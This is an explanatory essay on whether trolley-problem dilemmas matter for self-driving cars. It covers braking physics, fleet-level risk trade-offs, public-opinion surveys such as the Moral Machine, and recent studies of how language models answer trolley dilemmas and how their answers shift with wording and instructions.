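In 2026 David Twohig, a former director at the driverless taxi company Waymo, dismissed the trolley problem as a subject for journalists and philosophers. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he said engineers design a self-driving car never to get into such a situation and never to react too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes that its vehicles could face such a dilemma.

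Good driving prevents many forced choices, but not all of them. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it brakes instantly. If a child runs out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, the car will hit her. To be sure of stopping, it would have to pass the van at 40 km/h, or at 20 km/h if a child could appear 2 metres ahead. Few passengers would put up with a car that slowed to 20 km/h beside every parked van.

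An unavoidable crash forces a choice only if the car could hit somebody else instead. Nyholm reports two philosophers who doubt that this will happen. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash will also be too fast to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that when a car is working normally and someone is within its braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Her argument has considerable support from physics. In the example, braking lowers the speed at which the car hits the child from 50 km/h to 29 km/h, which greatly improves her chances. Because tyres have limited grip, a car that steers sharply cannot brake as hard and may skid.

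Davnall's argument doesn't cover a car whose brakes have failed. Always braking in a straight line is also a pre-set rule, and probably a good one, but a company that adopts it still has to defend it to people who would swerve to save five.

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan made a similar point in a 2016 paper, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints with notes. They argued that programmers need a decision rule even for situations that never arise, and that unlikely events will happen once there are millions of self-driving cars. If a forced choice occurred once in every billion kilometres, a car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year would meet one about every 67,000 years, but ten million such cars would meet 150 a year between them.

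Nobody knows how often self-driving cars face trolley-like choices, and the best-known early crashes do not suggest that it happens often. Nyholm describes a Google car that hit a bus in 2016, and a Tesla on autopilot that drove into a white lorry the same year because its sensors did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. These cars misjudged what was in front of them, so a rule about whom to hit would not have helped.

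Keeling answers the engineers by comparing trolley cases with the ideal gas law, which describes a gas simpler than any real one but still helps physicists understand how gases behave. In the same way, an unrealistic crash can help people work out what they care about, however rarely such crashes happen. The comparison is a good defence of using trolley cases to test principles, but it gives less support to programming cars directly from people's verdicts. Physicists know when real gases depart from the law and how to correct for it, whereas nobody has a comparable method for turning verdicts about deaths that are certain into verdicts about a 3% risk.

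### Small risks across a fleet

In 2019 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan described what is now known as the statistical trolley problem, a version that doesn't require an unavoidable crash. A car passing between a lorry and a cyclist has to divide the space between them. Suppose moving 10 centimetres away from the lorry lowers the risk of a death in the car by 3 in a billion and raises the cyclist's risk of death by 2 in a billion. Neither the people in the car nor the cyclist would notice the difference. But if cars do this ten billion times a year, the shift saves about 30 people in cars and kills about 20 more cyclists.

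Bonnefon and his colleagues compared such choices to bull bars, the steel bars that some drivers fit to the front of their vehicles. The bars protect the vehicle but make a collision more dangerous for pedestrians. The added danger is hard to see in any single crash but appears in the statistics, and European regulators restricted the bars.

This is a better answer to the engineers than the appeal to rare emergencies, because they have to decide how much room every car gives cyclists. But the problem has less in common with the original trolley cases. The car doesn't use anybody's body to save someone else, and nobody can say which cyclists would otherwise have lived. Under the minimise-deaths rule, the shift is right because it saves ten lives overall. The main objection is that cyclists would bear more risk so that people in cars could bear less. Comparing Switch with Footbridge does little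 to resolve that objection, and the arguments about sharing risk fairly are more useful.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, also thinks that runaway trolleys distract people from more important design choices. A self-driving car cannot detect everything around it, so she expects it to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. In its standard form, the value of the car's situation is

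V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a)V(b′) ]

where b(s) is the probability the car assigns to the world being in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state. The sensors might next detect o, after which the car would update its probabilities to b′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The car repeats this calculation many times a second and never faces a single moment of decision like the bystander's.

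On this account, engineers make the moral choices when they define R, for example by deciding how much a near miss matters compared with a late arrival. Roff concludes that trolley cases are the wrong place to look for ethical problems. That seems right for most of a car's decisions, but whoever defines R still has to decide whether to add up the risks to different people. Cases with simple numbers are a good way to examine that question.

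### Risk and responsibility

In 2016, Nyholm and Jilles Smids criticised the comparison between trolleys and cars, partly because the bystander at the switch knows what each option will do, while a car's programmers can only estimate risks. Philosophers can add probabilities to a trolley case, but this may change people's verdicts, since many people who would not let a car kill someone would let it expose that person to a tiny risk.

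Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Nyholm describes students who ask whether they would go to prison for pushing the man off the bridge, and teachers who tell them to set the law aside. Nobody can set the law aside after a real crash. Google accepted part of the blame for hitting the bus and changed its software to predict buses better. Tesla denied responsibility for its crash, and Uber offered Herzberg's family a financial settlement. Philosophers can still use a case that leaves out responsibility to refute a principle, but not to work out what a manufacturer owes the people its cars injure.

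Nyholm now views the comparison more favourably, and argues that it is useful even when it fails, because listing the differences clarifies what matters about real crashes. This is true, but it is a modest defence of trolley cases.

### What people say they want

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys in 2015 with 1,928 people in the United States, paying them 25 cents each. Some of the results, as given in Science in the Classroom, appear below.

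| Question | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 182 | 76% said yes |
| Should a car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | Part of a survey of 451 | 23% approved |
| How likely would you be to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to save more people? | 259 | Median of 19 on a scale up to 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers |
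| Should the law require a car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten people? | Part of a survey of 376 | Average agreement of about 40 out of 100 |

People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers and wanted others to have them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. In the last survey, 393 participants were less willing to buy a car if the government required it to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and his colleagues concluded that such a requirement could increase deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would save 1,000 lives a year and the requirement would save another five. If the requirement delayed the cars by one week, about 19 more people would die, almost as many as the requirement would save in four years.

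The surveys are weak evidence that buyers would stay away. Participants imagined a product they could not yet buy, in a crash that was certain to happen. Someone who knew how rarely a car would have to sacrifice its passenger might care more about the price.

The same researchers and several colleagues then built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pairs of pictures and asked which people a self-driving car should kill, such as three grandfathers or four toddlers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a total of 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that people tended to spare humans rather than animals, larger groups rather than smaller ones, and the young rather than the old. Nyholm notes that countries differed over how far to favour the young and whether someone breaking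 traffic laws should be more liable to be hit.

The Moral Machine's forty million decisions are not a representative sample, because visitors chose to take part and young men were more likely than others to do so. Nassim JafariNaimi also objects that dilemmas of this sort reduce ethics to numbers. This criticism is fair to the Moral Machine, whose pictures show little besides who will die, but less fair to Foot and Thomson, who invented their cases to show that numbers are not all that matters.

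Awad and colleagues returned to the traditional cases in *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020). About four in five participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch, seven in ten in Loop and half in Footbridge. Acceptance rates varied widely between countries, but the three cases ranked in the same order in all 42. A pattern this widespread is hard to explain by the customs of any one society. Some people in every country seem to accept Switch but not Loop, although Thomson saw no major difference between them. The pattern does not show that these people are right, since a bias can be universal.

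Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray questioned the Moral Machine's results in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Visitors to the Moral Machine had to say which kind of person a car should kill, even if they thought it should not distinguish between them. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both kinds equally, most of their participants chose it. The original results may therefore show which way people lean when forced to choose, rather than how they want cars to choose. Engineers still cannot tell from this whether a car should save five people rather than one, because equal treatment could mean tossing a coin or counting each person as one.

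What people say may also differ from what they do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), the psychologist Dries Bostyn and his colleagues told participants that a machine was about to give five mice a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to one other mouse instead. More than four fifths of them pressed it, while only about two thirds of a group who merely imagined the situation said that they would. Participants' answers to trolley questions did not predict whether they pressed the button. (No mouse received a shock.)

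### Whether a majority can justify a rule

The Moral Machine's designers argue that researchers have a duty to find out what the public wants. Nyholm quotes them as saying that even if ethicists agreed on a rule, "their work would be useless if citizens were to disagree" and refuse to use the cars. Harris replies that a society should not settle matters of life and death by collecting gut reactions to cartoons. Roff adds that an experiment can show what people think, which may differ from what morality requires.

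Public opinion limits which rules can work in practice because, as the designers rightly say, a rule that nobody will accept saves no lives. But popularity does not make a rule right. If cars always swerved into cyclists, the nine tenths of the population who did not cycle might well vote to keep the rule. The Moral Machine's visitors favoured sparing the young over the old, a preference that German law forbids cars to follow. If each country followed its own majority, a car might also have to change whom it spares when it crossed a border.

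People's preferences are too inconsistent to follow. A majority thought it moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten people, but average support for legally requiring this was below the midpoint of the scale. A government that imposed the rule because of the first answer would be going against the second.

Majority opinion has more authority when several rules are defensible and a society has to pick one. For example, a vote could reasonably decide between two fair ways of sharing a small risk. But unlike people taking a trolley test on a website, voters can hear arguments first, including from those who would bear more of the risk, and they have to live with the result.

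### How language models answer

In most tests of language models, a researcher describes a dilemma in text and asks the model to choose. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 27 variants of the trolley problem to 14 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-3 and DeepSeek's R1. The models had to answer yes or no when asked whether they would pull the lever. The variants came from an online game in which millions of people had voted.

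Every model pulled the lever to kill one person instead of five, as 73% of the human players did. Every model also pulled it when the instructions said this would kill "yourself", whereas only 38% of players would, according to the paper's table of votes, although its text gives 82%. A model loses nothing by giving this answer, so the answer is poor evidence of self-sacrifice.

Ding and colleagues also told the models to follow various ethical outlooks, which changed the answers a great deal.

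| Outlook the model was told to follow | Share of "yes" answers across all 27 variants |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% |
| Altruism | 76% |
| None | 66% |
| Deontology (an ethics of duties) | 63% |
| Safety first | 44% |
| Obeying the law | 37% |
| Loyalty to family | 31% |

Some variants involve bribes or lobsters, so pulling the lever does not always save more people. Even so, the range from 31% to 82% shows how much a single line of instructions can change the answers. Under the deontological instruction, 14% of the explanations contradicted their answers, more than under any other outlook. With no outlook specified, the best models agreed with the human majority in only 59% of the variants.

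Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five more recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B), several of which already have successors. All five permitted the bystander to pull the lever in Switch, but they disagreed about versions of Footbridge. All five agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, about as many as if each model had tossed a coin.

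Madur then switched on each model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before it answers. The number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose to 6.7. Some of this rise would probably have happened without reasoning, because he had chosen those scenarios for their disagreement in the first run, and chance alone would make a second run less extreme. Reasoning changed 1% to 9% of each model's verdicts and 9% to 19% of the labels, such as "utilitarian", that the model gave its own approach. The label therefore seems a worse guide than the verdict to what the model will answer next time.

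Smaller models seem more reluctant to cause harm directly. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, including Switch, Footbridge and Transplant. Nine put avoiding direct harm to a person ahead of reducing total harm. A model with that priority could still pull the lever, which most people regard as less direct than a push.

### Preferring to do nothing

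A model's refusal to push may reflect an objection to pushing or just a preference for inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to distinguish these by asking each question in two versions. In one example, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, so the answers show a preference for inaction rather than for either outcome.

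Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 such pairs.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

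Within each family of models, the larger one was more consistent. Gemini-2.0-Flash hardly ever preferred inaction, but it often preferred action whatever the outcome, which is no better. The bias fell when Lee and colleagues asked the models for a moral principle before an answer, and rose when they asked for a tentative answer and then an argument against it.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem. Lee and colleagues selected pairs on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed, and the average rate of inaction was 30% on those pairs but about 17% on randomly selected ones. "No" also meant inaction in both versions, so a model that tended to say "no" to everything would look the same as one that preferred inaction. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that the models they tested were more biased towards inaction than people, and that most also leaned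 towards "no". A tester could tell the two biases apart by sometimes asking whether the driver should let the friend carry on, so that "yes" meant doing nothing.

The wording matters less in other tests. Madur presented ten dilemmas in two wordings each, and every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine dilemmas. But his rewordings didn't change what would happen if nobody acted, whereas Lee and colleagues reversed it. An engineer who asked a model whether a car should "leave its lane" could get a different result from one who asked whether it should "stay in its lane", even if both described the same crash.

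### Exchange rates between lives

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to work out how much models value different people's lives in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate the value of each outcome. For N lives of a certain kind, they then fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b depend on the kind of life. Two quantities are equivalent when their values are equal. For example, if a is 1 for two countries and b is 0 for the first and 0.69 for the second, two lives in the first are worth as much as one in the second, because ln 2 is about 0.69.

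By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Probably nobody chose this ranking on purpose, and a hospital or aid agency would not want it to influence a model's advice.

The figures are harder to interpret than the ranking. A logarithmic curve assumes that going from 10 lives to 100 adds the same value as going from 1 to 10, whereas under the minimise-deaths rule it would add ten times as much. An exchange rate calculated at one life may therefore be quite different at a thousand. The models also had to choose one of the two outcomes in each pair, a design that Bigman and Gray criticised in the Moral Machine. A useful follow-up would test whether the ranking holds when models can answer that the lives count equally.

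Madur tested five newer models differently, by varying details such as nationality, race, age or religion in ten dilemmas. Each model gave inconsistent verdicts on one to three dilemmas with reasoning switched off, and on one with it switched on. This is encouraging, but a model can give the same verdict on whether an act is permissible whatever the people's nationality, and still favour one nationality when it has to choose between two groups.

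### From written answers to actions

The trolley problem almost certainly appears many times in models' training data. Madur thinks that models may agree unanimously on easy cases partly because they have memorised what philosophers usually conclude. GPT-5.5's answer even included the textbook point that the workman in Switch, unlike the victims in some other variants, is not used as a means. A better test would use the same structure in an unfamiliar story, such as Kamm's turntable moved to a warehouse. If a model's verdict changed with the story, its original verdict probably came from recognising the old case rather than applying a principle.

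How researchers count refusals can also change the result. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a small model answered freely on 31 versions of the choice between five lives and one. It recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. The model's intervention rate is 95% if those 11 are left out, and 61% if they count as inaction, as refusals do in the tests by Singh and colleagues. Counting them as inaction makes sense for a machine that does nothing without an instruction, but they should not be treated as recommendations against intervening.

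Dasdan and colleagues also examined which of the model's artificial neurons were most active. Neurons whose descriptions mentioned ethics ranked higher in trolley cases than in other moral questions, but the study could not show whether they influenced the answers. A model's written explanation can't show this either, because it may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

Training on material unrelated to cars can change a model's answers about them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on simple economic games, one to pursue its own interests and the other to act as it would want everyone to act. They then asked both versions Bonnefon's questions. Both approved of cars that saved the larger number of people, but the self-interested version became less willing to buy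 one when family members would be on board. The original GPT-4o consistently put other people before itself. None of the three has a family or can ride in a car, so their answers show what kind of buyer each imitates.

Closer agreement with people would not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* reports that larger models tend to match the Moral Machine's human preferences more closely. A model that matched those preferences perfectly would favour the young over the old. If it also matched the majorities in Switch and Footbridge, it would reproduce two verdicts that philosophers have struggled to reconcile for fifty years, and nobody could predict from them what it would do in a new case.

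To know what a machine will do, people have to watch it act. *TPvG* (2026), a framework for testing models on choices that involve harm and self-interest, explicitly does not treat their outputs as proof of moral competence. A suitable test for a car would run its software through thousands of simulated crashes, giving it sensor data and control of the steering and brakes. Testers could then compare its behaviour with whatever rule a regulator had adopted.

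Singh and colleagues tried a written version of this comparison. They gave each model an ordered list of rules, such as never directly harming a person and then harming as few people as possible, and scored how well its choices followed the list. Average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Several models failed to follow priorities as simple as putting humans before animals. The test was easier than driving, because the description of each dilemma included what every action would do.
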